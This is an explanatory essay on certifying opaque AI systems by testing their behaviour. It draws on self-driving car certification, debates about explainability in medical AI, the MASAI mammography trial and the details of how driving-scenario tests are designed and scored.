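# Certifying black-box AI systems by testing their behaviour

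## What it means to certify a system by its behaviour

Certifying a system by its behaviour means testing what it does and deciding from the results whether people may use it, without an account of how it works inside. Driving examiners have always assessed learners this way, by watching them drive without asking how their brains work. Regulators now face the same task with self-driving cars and other AI systems, because much of the software comes from machine learning. Developers train a program on data instead of writing out its rules, so nobody can check the result rule by rule.

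In Singapore, every autonomous vehicle must satisfy the testers at CETRAN, a centre that the government set up with Nanyang Technological University, before it may use the city's roads. The first test, Milestone 1, takes place on a closed circuit and covers what *Autonomous Vehicles*, a guide from the Land Transport Authority (LTA), describes as basic manoeuvres. According to Lee (2025), in *ComfortDelGro to Test Selfdriving Shuttles in Punggol*, the testers check whether the vehicle stops for fixed and moving obstacles, can make an emergency stop, and keeps to the traffic rules while steering around objects. In December 2025 the transport company ComfortDelGro announced that its first shuttles had passed, and Fortune (2025) reported that trials on public roads would start with five of them.

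None of those checks involves reading the driving software. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked whether Singapore would bring in formal standards for the AI's decision-making before commercial vehicles arrived. In the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026), the acting transport minister replied with requirements for how the vehicles behave. Vehicles must cover enough distance on their actual route without a safety operator stepping in, and handle the traffic situations that arise there. The minister gave no figure for the distance, and added that the industry's technical guidelines, last updated in 2021, were under review.

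### Secret, or not understood

Engineers call a system a black box when the person judging it can see only its inputs and outputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) defines a black box more generally as something whose inner mechanisms are unknown to the observer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two reasons the mechanisms can be unknown. The system can be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner can be keeping it secret.

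COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, seems to be opaque only because it is secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that its documentation suggests a model people could understand if they were allowed to see it. Deep neural networks tend to be opaque because people can't understand how they work. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) connects this to the way people build them, because developers who use machine learning have limited influence over how the program solves its task. The program may find a solution no engineer would have thought of, which is a large part of the appeal, but the engineer can then explain little about it. A system can also be both secret and incomprehensible.

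The distinction matters because a regulator can overcome secrecy by using its legal powers to demand the design documents and read them in confidence. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's supervised driving software in 2026. It points out in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information which it cannot always pass on, so the public knows less about the software than RDW does. A legal order does not help when a network's own developers do not understand it, because the regulator could have every number inside the network and still not know what the car will do when a van swerves.

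The term "black box" describes how a tester chooses to judge a system as much as it describes the system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a Tesla and Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a track. They fitted the Tesla with a satellite-positioning unit so that their equipment could start each situation at the right moment, but the car otherwise relied on its own sensors. Anyone can download Autoware's code, but the team did not use it to design the tests.

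### Three ways to test

A tester who can observe only the car's behaviour can ask whether the car can do a particular thing, how often it fails in ordinary use, or whether anyone can make it fail. Each question requires a different kind of test.

Testers use set scenarios to assess a car's ability. The tester fully specifies each situation and a marking rule in advance, runs the car through the situations, and records a pass or a failure for each. The tester can then add up the results by skill. Such a skill is usually called a behavioural competency. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use the term to mean the ability of an automated driving system (the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is switched on) to operate in the traffic it will regularly meet. Examples include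 keeping in lane and responding to a pedestrian. They compare this part of their method to a human driving test.

Statistical tests measure how often the system fails. They use a large amount of driving, on real roads or in simulated traffic, with easy and hard moments in the same proportions as in real use. The result is a number, such as crashes per million miles, with a margin of uncertainty that narrows as the miles build up. Testers don't have to think of the dangerous situations beforehand, because they arise in traffic, but they arise slowly. The Michigan crash records that Liu and colleagues use imply about three crashes per million miles for an average human driver, so a tester may drive for a very long time without seeing a crash.

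Probes are inputs that a tester picks because they might expose a weakness, even if they would be unusual in ordinary use. For example, a tester who suspects that a self-driving car misjudges motorcycles will test it with motorcycles. A probe may reveal a specific failure that other people can reproduce and engineers can repair. One confirmed failure is enough to show that the weakness exists. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because the car may be sound or the tester may have looked in the wrong places, and the search does not provide a failure rate in either case.

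Real test programmes blur these distinctions. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through simulated traffic in which other vehicles misbehaved far more often than human drivers do, mainly to estimate a crash rate. In one test at a small roundabout, another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position, the software replanned its path, and an error left the car stuck. No one was looking for that fault, but it is the kind that probes are meant to find, and the developers fixed it.

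### One car cuts in

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from a single manoeuvre. The car under test is driving along a city street when a car in the next lane moves into the space ahead of it.

Before testing, someone has to define the system's operational design domain, which states where and when it is supposed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as well as features of the road and the traffic. For Autoware, Liu and colleagues set the domain as typical American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. Testers use the domain to decide which situations are worth building. The certificate also applies only within that domain, so a pass in Autoware's is no evidence about cut-ins at night or in snow.

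"A car cuts in" is a scenario, a type of situation with adjustable parameters. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, give the example of an overtaking manoeuvre in which one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another and finishes 5 to 10 metres in front of it. Because these distances are ranges, the description fits infinitely many overtakes. A test case, which Bartocci and colleagues call a concrete scenario, is a scenario with every parameter fixed. In the Michigan version of the cut-in, the intruding car holds its speed and follows a set curve across the lane, so the only parameters left to choose are the gap between the cars when it starts to move over and the difference in their speeds.

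How hard a car must brake when another vehicle cuts in depends on the gap between them and how fast it is closing. Ignoring reaction time, a car closing at speed v across a gap d must slow down by at least v²/(2d) to avoid a collision. With a 30-metre gap and a closing speed of 2 metres per second, that is about 0.07 metres per second squared, and easing off the accelerator is enough. With an 8-metre gap and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, it is 4 metres per second squared, which requires hard braking. A report that a car "handles cut-ins" therefore means little unless the reader knows which gaps and closing speeds the testers used.

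They also need a pass criterion, a rule for deciding whether a test case passes. Liu and colleagues ran each case three times, because the software does not behave identically every time, and failed the case if any run ended in a collision. They built 36 cut-in cases, and Autoware passed them all. But the criterion covered only collisions, and by their measure the car overreacted to the intruding vehicle in 81% of cases. A rule that also penalised needless hard braking, which can get a car hit from behind, would have produced a different result from the same driving.

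An operational profile records how often each kind of situation arises in real use. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic to find out how common different gaps and speed differences are. A full profile for a city car would also need the number of cut-ins per mile, and equivalent data for junctions, cyclists, parked vans and everything else on the route. A failure rate is meaningful only with a profile, because it is the number of failures per mile (or per hour, or per use) under stated conditions. The same car will have different failure rates on quiet suburban roads and in a city centre at rush hour.

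### Competence and risk

A certificate can claim either that the car has some minimum competence, such as being able to deal with a cut-in, or that its risk in use is below a stated level, such as the crash rate per mile of an average human driver. The first claim does not imply the second, though people easily treat it as if it did.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let f be the number of times per mile that the car meets a given kind of situation, and p the chance that it crashes when it does. The crash rate is then the sum over all kinds of situation:

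crash rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

A competence test is evidence about one of the p's. A risk claim is about the whole sum.

Most obviously, the other terms may be large. Autoware, which had passed every cut-in case, crashed about three times per thousand miles in the simulated city traffic of Liu and colleagues, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. But Autoware also failed 8 of the 14 competencies in the set, so its record in traffic is unsurprising. A car that passed all 14 and still crashed that often would be stronger evidence. The crash rate also comes from a simulation that gave the software the true positions of other road users, so it did not have to detect them. The result still shows that a system can pass the tests for one skill and have a very poor overall record.

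Even passing every skill on the list would not show that a car is safe, because a short test can easily miss a crash risk that is small in each encounter but disastrous over many miles. For example, a hypothetical car that crashes at random in one of every thousand cut-ins would have about a 90% chance of passing all 108 runs of the Michigan cut-in test (36 cases, three times each). If it met a cut-in every ten miles, it would crash about once every 10,000 miles from cut-ins alone, more than 30 times as often as the average Michigan driver crashes from all causes.

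The f's are also a problem because they depend partly on the car being tested. Liu and colleagues point out that a car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will be cut off more often than one that drops back. A cut-in test starts when the other car begins to change lanes. The cars are already side by side by then, so the tester learns nothing about how they got there.

A low crash rate also doesn't guarantee that a car can handle situations that rarely come up on its route. This is one reason for an authority to want both kinds of evidence. Singapore's procedure includes both, starting with manoeuvres on a closed circuit and moving later to a period of monitored driving on the real route.

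Risk claims can also differ by only a word or two. When RDW first announced the approval of Tesla's software, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", citing its strict monitoring of the driver. In the June explanation this had become "at least as safe as", a weaker claim that takes less evidence to support. RDW supports it with more than 1,000 test runs of its own and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, and reports that Dutch owners have since covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". The explanation does not define a relevant incident, so the figure cannot serve as a failure rate. Independent researchers quoted by Reuters called the safety statistics Tesla supplied misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026); RDW answers that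 it checked the manufacturer's data and did not rely on it alone. Because the software is driver assistance and a person remains responsible at the wheel, the record reflects the driver and the software together.

A mechanistic explanation would instead describe which parts of the software detect the intruding car and how they turn the gap and the closing speed into braking. It would therefore show when the braking must fail, including under conditions that no tester has tried. People disagree about whether anyone can produce such an explanation for a large learned system, and whether approval should wait until someone does.

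## Why some prefer testing to explanation

The best-known argument against waiting for explanations comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex London made it in 2019, in reply to critics who wanted hospitals to replace the most accurate diagnostic software with simpler programs that doctors could follow. London puts accuracy first, but he also wants clinical trials and limits on what each program may do. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, takes him to hold that only accuracy matters, which is slightly unfair.

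### Aspirin, lithium and the case for accuracy

London begins with the expectation that experts can explain their advice, as structural engineers usually can. An engineer who has specified a thick beam can point to the load, the span and the strength of the steel, and show how changing one would affect the others. Engineers can do this because people understand the causes that keep a bridge standing.

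Medicine has much less of this knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They knew the drugs helped, and London thinks that was reason enough to prescribe them.

Wrong explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that removing more tissue would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who were not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never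 approved, although there was presumably a plausible explanation of why each would work.

London also argues that when doctors adjust a treatment for someone older or sicker than the patients in the trials, it is often unclear what information they are using, or whether an equally qualified colleague would do the same. So a hospital that rejects opaque software may be choosing opaque human judgement, which is harder to test.

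Even seeing everything inside the software might not help much, because the software learns associations rather than causes. For example, a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital may give weight to a negative cocaine test. A doctor who finds this out still doesn't know what the test has to do with the patient's illness, or what to do differently.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, regulators should ask for evidence of accuracy before they ask for an explanation. They should approve a program for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the program on data from varied places and look for conditions in which it fails. They should then compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

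In a 2018 interview with Wired, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations from AI systems, since people can't explain most of what they do either. He thought regulators should judge these systems by how they perform. That leaves open the conditions under which performance should be measured and what it should be compared with.

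London's argument applies only partly to driving. Engineers understand the physics of braking about as well as they understand bridges, so a regulator could reasonably expect a car maker to explain how hard a car should brake at a given gap and closing speed. Predicting what a cyclist will do next is more like medicine. Even for braking, engineers can't tell from the physics alone whether a learned program's decisions are consistent with it.

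### Explanations made after the fact

When a law or a hospital requires an explanation of a deep neural network, developers usually use a second program to generate one. Babic, Gerke and colleagues describe this method in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). The second program looks for a simple formula whose outputs resemble the network's, often only for cases close to the one in question. It then presents the formula, or the factors that weigh most in it, as the reason for the decision, even though the network, not the formula, makes the decision.

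*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the weakness with two loan applicants and LIME, a widely used program of this kind. LIME fits a straight-line formula to the network's behaviour around the first applicant and reports how heavily income and debt counted. It would fit a different line for the second applicant, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere.

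For example, suppose a bank's program scores applicants by squaring a single number, x. Near x = 1, the線 closest straight line to the score is 2x − 1, so each unit of x appears to be worth two points. Near x = 3, the closest line is 6x − 9, and each unit appears to be worth six. Each line is accurate near the applicant it was fitted to, but using the first to predict the score of an applicant with x = 3 gives 5, when the real score is 9.

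Babic and Gerke's group think such explanations give users a false sense that they understand the software. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also change the explanation, which would give a doctor good reason to distrust it. They recommend that regulators put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it. This would be stricter than the practice they described, in which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared most AI medical devices on evidence that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

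Some who prefer testing make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine. For these decisions they would use a model built to be understandable, even if it is less accurate, because patients deserve a fair procedure as well as a good result.

Rudin also has a low opinion of after-the-fact explanations, but would go much further and use readable models for high-stakes decisions generally. Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, quotes Rudin's suggested rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Mayo replies that someone still has to show how well each model performs. Doctors at Duke University used a model to choose chemotherapy for breast cancer patients before anyone had properly validated it. The model failed, even though it was probably not a black box in the AI sense.

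Rudin's rule would have little downside if readable models were usually as accurate as black boxes, and Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between readability and accuracy. Babic and Gerke's group accept this for records with a modest number of meaningful entries, such as age and blood pressure, but expect readable models to be less accurate with images. Self-driving cars rely heavily on images, so the rule may be least useful for the systems to which vehicle regulators would most like to apply it.

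After-the-fact explanations also have defenders. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that they only approximate the model, but argues that they can still give users a working understanding of it, make doctors and software more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Researchers can test the accuracy claim by giving the explanations to only some users. According to Buijsman, most such experiments have found little or no improvement, and people who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the software would do next. A few found that people relied less on wrong answers when researchers had designed the explanation to make a particular answer easy to check. That is a good reason to want such explanations, but they help users catch mistakes without revealing much about how the network works.

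### When people use the software badly

Buijsman's main objection to London is that accurate software doesn't always lead to accurate decisions. In most high-stakes uses a person sees the software's output and then decides, and people are bad at knowing when to follow it.

People sometimes ignore good advice from software. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could consult software that was right 86% of the time scored 53.9%, because they usually kept their first answer when the software gave a different one. At other times, people stop paying attention. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job candidates with the help of software. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose software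 was 75% accurate.

Bad advice can mislead experts too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the inexperienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in a clinic.

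These results count heavily against approving software on its own accuracy score, but not against testing, since researchers found every one of these problems by watching what people and software did together. Babic and Gerke's group had already asked for tests with the intended users. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, its outcomes are no reason to object to it.

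The same distinction applies to cars. With driver assistance such as Tesla's, the driver may trust the software too much or too little, so a regulator has to test the driver and software together. When a car does all the driving itself, there is no driver to override its decisions, good or bad.

### A randomised trial of an opaque system

The strongest evidence that testing can work without explanation comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial used Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network common in image analysis.

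Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

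The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the software had given low scores to cancers that a single radiologist then missed, this rate should have been higher.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
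| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises. That analysis also found that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The researchers decided beforehand to count the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the usual one. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is an 18% increase, so the procedure narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

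These conclusions don't depend on knowing what the network looks for in a mammogram. Random assignment made the two groups of women alike apart from how the programme screened them, so the researchers could attribute the extra detections to the procedure. They also tested radiologists and software together, which addresses Buijsman's worry that accurate software may not lead to good decisions. The trial had to be very large, though. Even with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates work out at only roughly 82 interval cancers against 93.

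The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. An explanation of the network wouldn't show which, since that depends on how the tumours would have grown.

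### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Aspirin has the same chemistry in every pharmacy, and human biology changes too slowly to matter to drug regulators, but software and the setting it is used in can change within months. The comparison of Transpara versions found that the newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, against 87.1% for version 1.7, which the MASAI trial used. The update may be an improvement, but it also changes which women's mammograms are read by a second radiologist, and the trial's results are for the older version.

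The images can change as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a two-stage evaluation of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers first ran it on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, where it found a larger share of cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the score at which the software flags a mammogram. Anyone who approved the software on the first stage alone would have missed the need for this change.

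The people using an AI tool may also change. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. After their clinics started using AI routinely, they found at least one such growth in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, the tool made its users worse at working without it, and a short trial of the tool in use would not have detected that.

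A supporter of the drug analogy can answer that patients in clinics have always differed from patients in trials, and that regulators handle this by limiting a drug's approved uses and monitoring its effects after approval. Software has some advantages over drugs, since a hospital can keep using one version and test a new one alongside it, without acting on the results, before relying on it. This answer is reasonable, but it supports a narrower approval than people usually have in mind when they mention aspirin. The approval would cover one version under stated conditions, and a change to either would require new tests.

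### Four uses of an explanation

People who ask for an explanation may want to predict how a system will perform in new conditions, find the cause of a fault, work out who is responsible for a mistake, or contest a decision about themselves. Testing serves some of these purposes much better than others.

The explanations developers can currently provide don't predict a network's outputs well, though a correct account of its workings would predict them better than any set of tests. A tester can at least try the network in some of the new conditions. Without such tests, failures can go unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and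 about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Ordinary performance data exposed the failure, but only after the hospitals had been relying on the software.

Performance data can sometimes locate a fault too. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The moon's colour and shape make the cause easy to guess. Obermeyer and colleagues found a less obvious fault in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to Sánchez, they compared its scores with how ill the patients were, and found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The program predicted future spending as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally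 ill. The team found the fault without seeing inside the program, though they needed to know what the developers had trained it to predict.

Other faults are very hard to find this way. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that estimated which pneumonia patients would die, and that rated people with asthma as safer than average. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The network would therefore have looked correct in a test against those records, even though a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that nobody should use it for a different decision without validating it for that decision. But a full trial of that use could mean withholding intensive care from people with asthma. For this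 kind of fault a readable model is clearly better than testing, because anyone who read a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death would object straight away.

Researchers can also look for faults inside a network by finding the parts that produce a behaviour and altering them. Buijsman considers this promising, but notes that the changes don't always have the intended effect, because the parts interact. Anyone who makes such a repair still has to test the result.

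Deciding who is responsible for harm depends less on explaining how a system works than people tend to assume. If a regulator has approved a system for stated conditions, records of its use can show whether it performed worse than its maker promised or whether someone used it outside those conditions. Those facts help to decide who should answer for the harm. They help less when a doctor has followed bad advice from an approved program. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. By September 2026 the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England had received its first claims that named AI as a possible factor. Sánchez endorses the barrister Daniel Sokol's advice that doctors should record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than the fact that the software made it.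 Doctors can do this without understanding the software.

Testing helps least when someone wants to contest a decision. A patient who has been refused treatment learns almost nothing from hearing that the program is right 95% of the time. The patient can correct a mistake in the data, if the hospital discloses it, and Babic and Gerke's group suggest letting people rerun a program with altered inputs to see what would change the answer. This kind of test is useful, but it may show that being five years younger would have moved the patient up the list without explaining why age should count. Buijsman argues that people need to know the reasoning to dispute it. Several philosophers whom Buijsman discusses add that people have a right to the reasoning even when providing it would not improve the results, because they should have some control over decisions that shape their lives.

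### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu accept that the person is owed reasons, but think most people have been asking for the wrong kind. They distinguish a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act whether or not it moved anyone. After-the-fact explanations are meant to give motivating reasons for what software does, but they fail to. They propose that the people who use the software should supply normative reasons instead.

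Some who prefer testing compare it to an appeal court. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what the trial judge was thinking. They also give the example of a waiting list for kidneys. Fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, occupy the first 50 places, and fifty Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, occupy the rest. It is hard to see what could justify this order, and anyone can see the problem without knowing how the software produced the list.

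Being able to understand a system isn't enough to make it trustworthy. In one thought experiment, a simple, fully readable program ranks patients on sensible grounds, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood the program would trust it less because of that rule.

On this view, tests show who gets what, which people the software is wrong about, and how often. People then have to argue about whether those results are morally acceptable, a judgment its supporters don't want to hand over to a machine.

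The weak point is that someone can often find a respectable reason for a decision the software made on a bad basis. If it had ranked Tom 57th because of his postcode, a hospital might still be able to defend the ranking by pointing to his good health. The authors admit that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Looking at many decisions gives some protection, because a program that relies on postcodes will tend to treat similar patients from different areas differently. Tom would need the other patients' results to show that, and he is unlikely to have them.

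The authors would require a justification for each automated decision that concerns scarce resources or has very severe consequences, but not for each prediction of a high-frequency system such as a share-trading program. A self-driving car is hard to classify because it adjusts its speed and steering far too often for anyone to justify each adjustment, but one of them may kill a pedestrian, whose family could reasonably ask why anyone had allowed the car on the road. To answer them, the authority that approved it would need to show how it had tested the car and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

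## How a driving-scenario test is built, run and marked

Before a cut-in test, someone has to decide where both cars start, how fast they are going and how sharply the other car moves over. The same car can pass or fail depending on those decisions.

### From a sentence to a test case

Engineers usually work out a scenario's details in stages. Bartocci and colleagues trace the practice to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, and list four levels of description. The cut-in examples below are only illustrations.

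| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A car in the next lane moves in ahead of the test car |
| Abstract | The same situation in a formal language that a computer can check | At the start, car B is in the lane to the left of car A. At the end, B is in A's lane and ahead of A |
| Logical | The quantities that can vary, with a range for each | A gap of 1 to 40 metres and a closing speed of 0 to 10 metres per second |
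| Concrete | One value for every quantity | A gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second |

A simulator or a track crew can run only the concrete version, also called a test case. A regulator and a manufacturer can easily agree that a car must cope with cut-ins, but they are more likely to disagree about the ranges, because a minimum gap of 15 metres makes the test easy, while a gap of half a metre may make it impossible to pass.

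Writing out concrete scenarios by hand is slow, so Bartocci and colleagues built a program, RoadLogic, that produces them from an abstract description. It finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, turns it into realistic paths, and runs the simulation. It then keeps the recording only if it matches the description. RoadLogic takes minutes and can generate many variants of one manoeuvre, but the tester still has to decide which variants are worth running.

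### Choosing the cut-ins

Liu and colleagues choose their cases by how hard the car would have to brake. Their Behavioral Competency Test, published in October 2026, covers 14 skills from an earlier University of Michigan list. Those skills correspond to the crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county.

For cut-ins, the tester chooses only the gap and the difference in speed. The tester can't set a black-box car's speed, so the team first let Autoware drive on an empty road and recorded the speed it settled at, 8.3 metres per second (about 19 mph). They used that as its expected speed to work out how risky each case would be. A case begins when the other car first moves sideways and ends when the cars collide or can no longer collide.

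The team then used the 11,701 recorded cut-ins to sort every combination of gap and speed difference into five risk levels. In Part II they give the thresholds, in metres per second squared:

| Risk level | Braking needed | Roughly how human drivers braked | In the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 | The gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | The next 70% | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | The next 9% | Yes |
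| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | The hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Beyond the grip of tyres on a dry road | No |

A car closing at speed v across a gap d must brake at v²/(2d) to stop in time. At 8 metres per second, an 8-metre gap requires braking at 4 metres per second squared, which is medium risk. A 5-metre gap requires 6.4 metres per second squared, which is high risk. A 4-metre gap requires 8 metres per second squared, and no car could stop in time.

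The team placed test cases more densely where the risk was higher, because nearly all cases drawn at random from real traffic would have been easy. The share of cases a car passes therefore doesn't measure how often it would fail in real traffic.

### What the confidence figure assumes

Nobody can run every combination of gap and speed difference, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case would very probably pass others with nearly the same gap and speed difference. These similar cases form a neighbourhood around the passed case with radius 1/δ(c), where c stands for the values that define the passed case and δ(c) for its risk. A pass in a higher-risk case therefore counts as evidence about a smaller area than a pass in a lower-risk one.

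Liu and colleagues then define their confidence after n passed cases, and the smallest number of cases that reaches a target P*, such as 95%:

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(A | c, {c₁, …, cₙ}) q(c) dc

n* = min { n : Conf(n) > P* }

Here A is a crash, c₁ to cₙ are the passed cases, and the integral runs over the area covered by their neighbourhoods. The term p is the chance that the car would crash in case c, given the passes nearby, and q(c) is a weight that adds up to 1 over the area. The integral is therefore a weighted average of the chance of a hidden failure, and Conf(n) is 1 minus that average. The weight does not depend on how often each situation arises in traffic, so Conf(n) is not the chance of avoiding a crash in a real cut-in.

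Everything depends on p. The team assume that it follows this rule, in which the product covers every passed case whose neighbourhood contains c:

p(A | c, {c₁, …, cₙ}) ∝ δ(c) × ∏ p(A | c, cᵢ)

The factor δ(c) drops out of the integral because q(c) is proportional to 1/δ(c). The number of cases needed still depends on r, the chance of failure that remains after one nearby pass. If we assume for simplicity that r is the same everywhere, a case inside k neighbourhoods has a failure chance of rᵏ. If r is 0.04, covering the area once gives 96% confidence. If r is 0.3, the tester has to cover every point three times to get past 95%, and if r is 0.5, five times. The same target could therefore require roughly five times as many cases, depending on r, which the test does not measure.

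Testers could estimate r by running extra cases at random points near the passed ones and counting the crashes. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues instead set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed case to 1, which makes r zero. The formula then gives 100% confidence over the covered area after a single pass. Part II states a 95% confidence level for the cut-in cases, but the driving results cannot have produced that figure under this assumption.

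The assumption is often reasonable for braking, since a car that stops in time with an 8-metre gap will usually do so with a 9-metre gap. It is less reliable when software can switch abruptly between behaviours. The fault that left Autoware stuck at a roundabout appeared only when the other vehicle was in one particular position relative to it, so passing tests at positions on either side would not have revealed the fault.

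Low-risk cases are not reliably safe either. In the test where another vehicle joins a roundabout, two low-risk cases ended in a collision in all six runs. Autoware went ahead of the other vehicle and then braked almost to a stop, and the other vehicle ran into it from behind. The method runs few tests in low-risk areas because it assumes that one pass there is strong evidence about nearby cases, so a failure is easiest to miss in these areas.

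### What Autoware failed

A car passes a competency only if it avoids a collision in every run of every case. Liu and colleagues ran 783 cases three times each, and Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. As in the crash-rate simulation, the software received the true positions of everything nearby, so the results cover only how it responds to what is around it.

Liu and colleagues released an earlier version of the study in May 2025. It also reported 6 passes out of 14, but not the same six. The table shows every competency that Autoware failed in at least one version. The 2025 column counts cases and the 2026 column counts runs, with three runs per case.

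| Situation | 2025: cases with a collision | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| A car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 (2.6%) |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Another car turns right into its path | 39 of 72 | 6 of 216 (2.8%) |
| Autoware turns right | 11 of 37 | 36 of 111 (32.4%) |
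| A vehicle joins the roundabout it is on | 55 of 74 | 102 of 222 (45.9%) |
| Another car turns left across its path | 21 of 57 | 165 of 297 (55.6%) |
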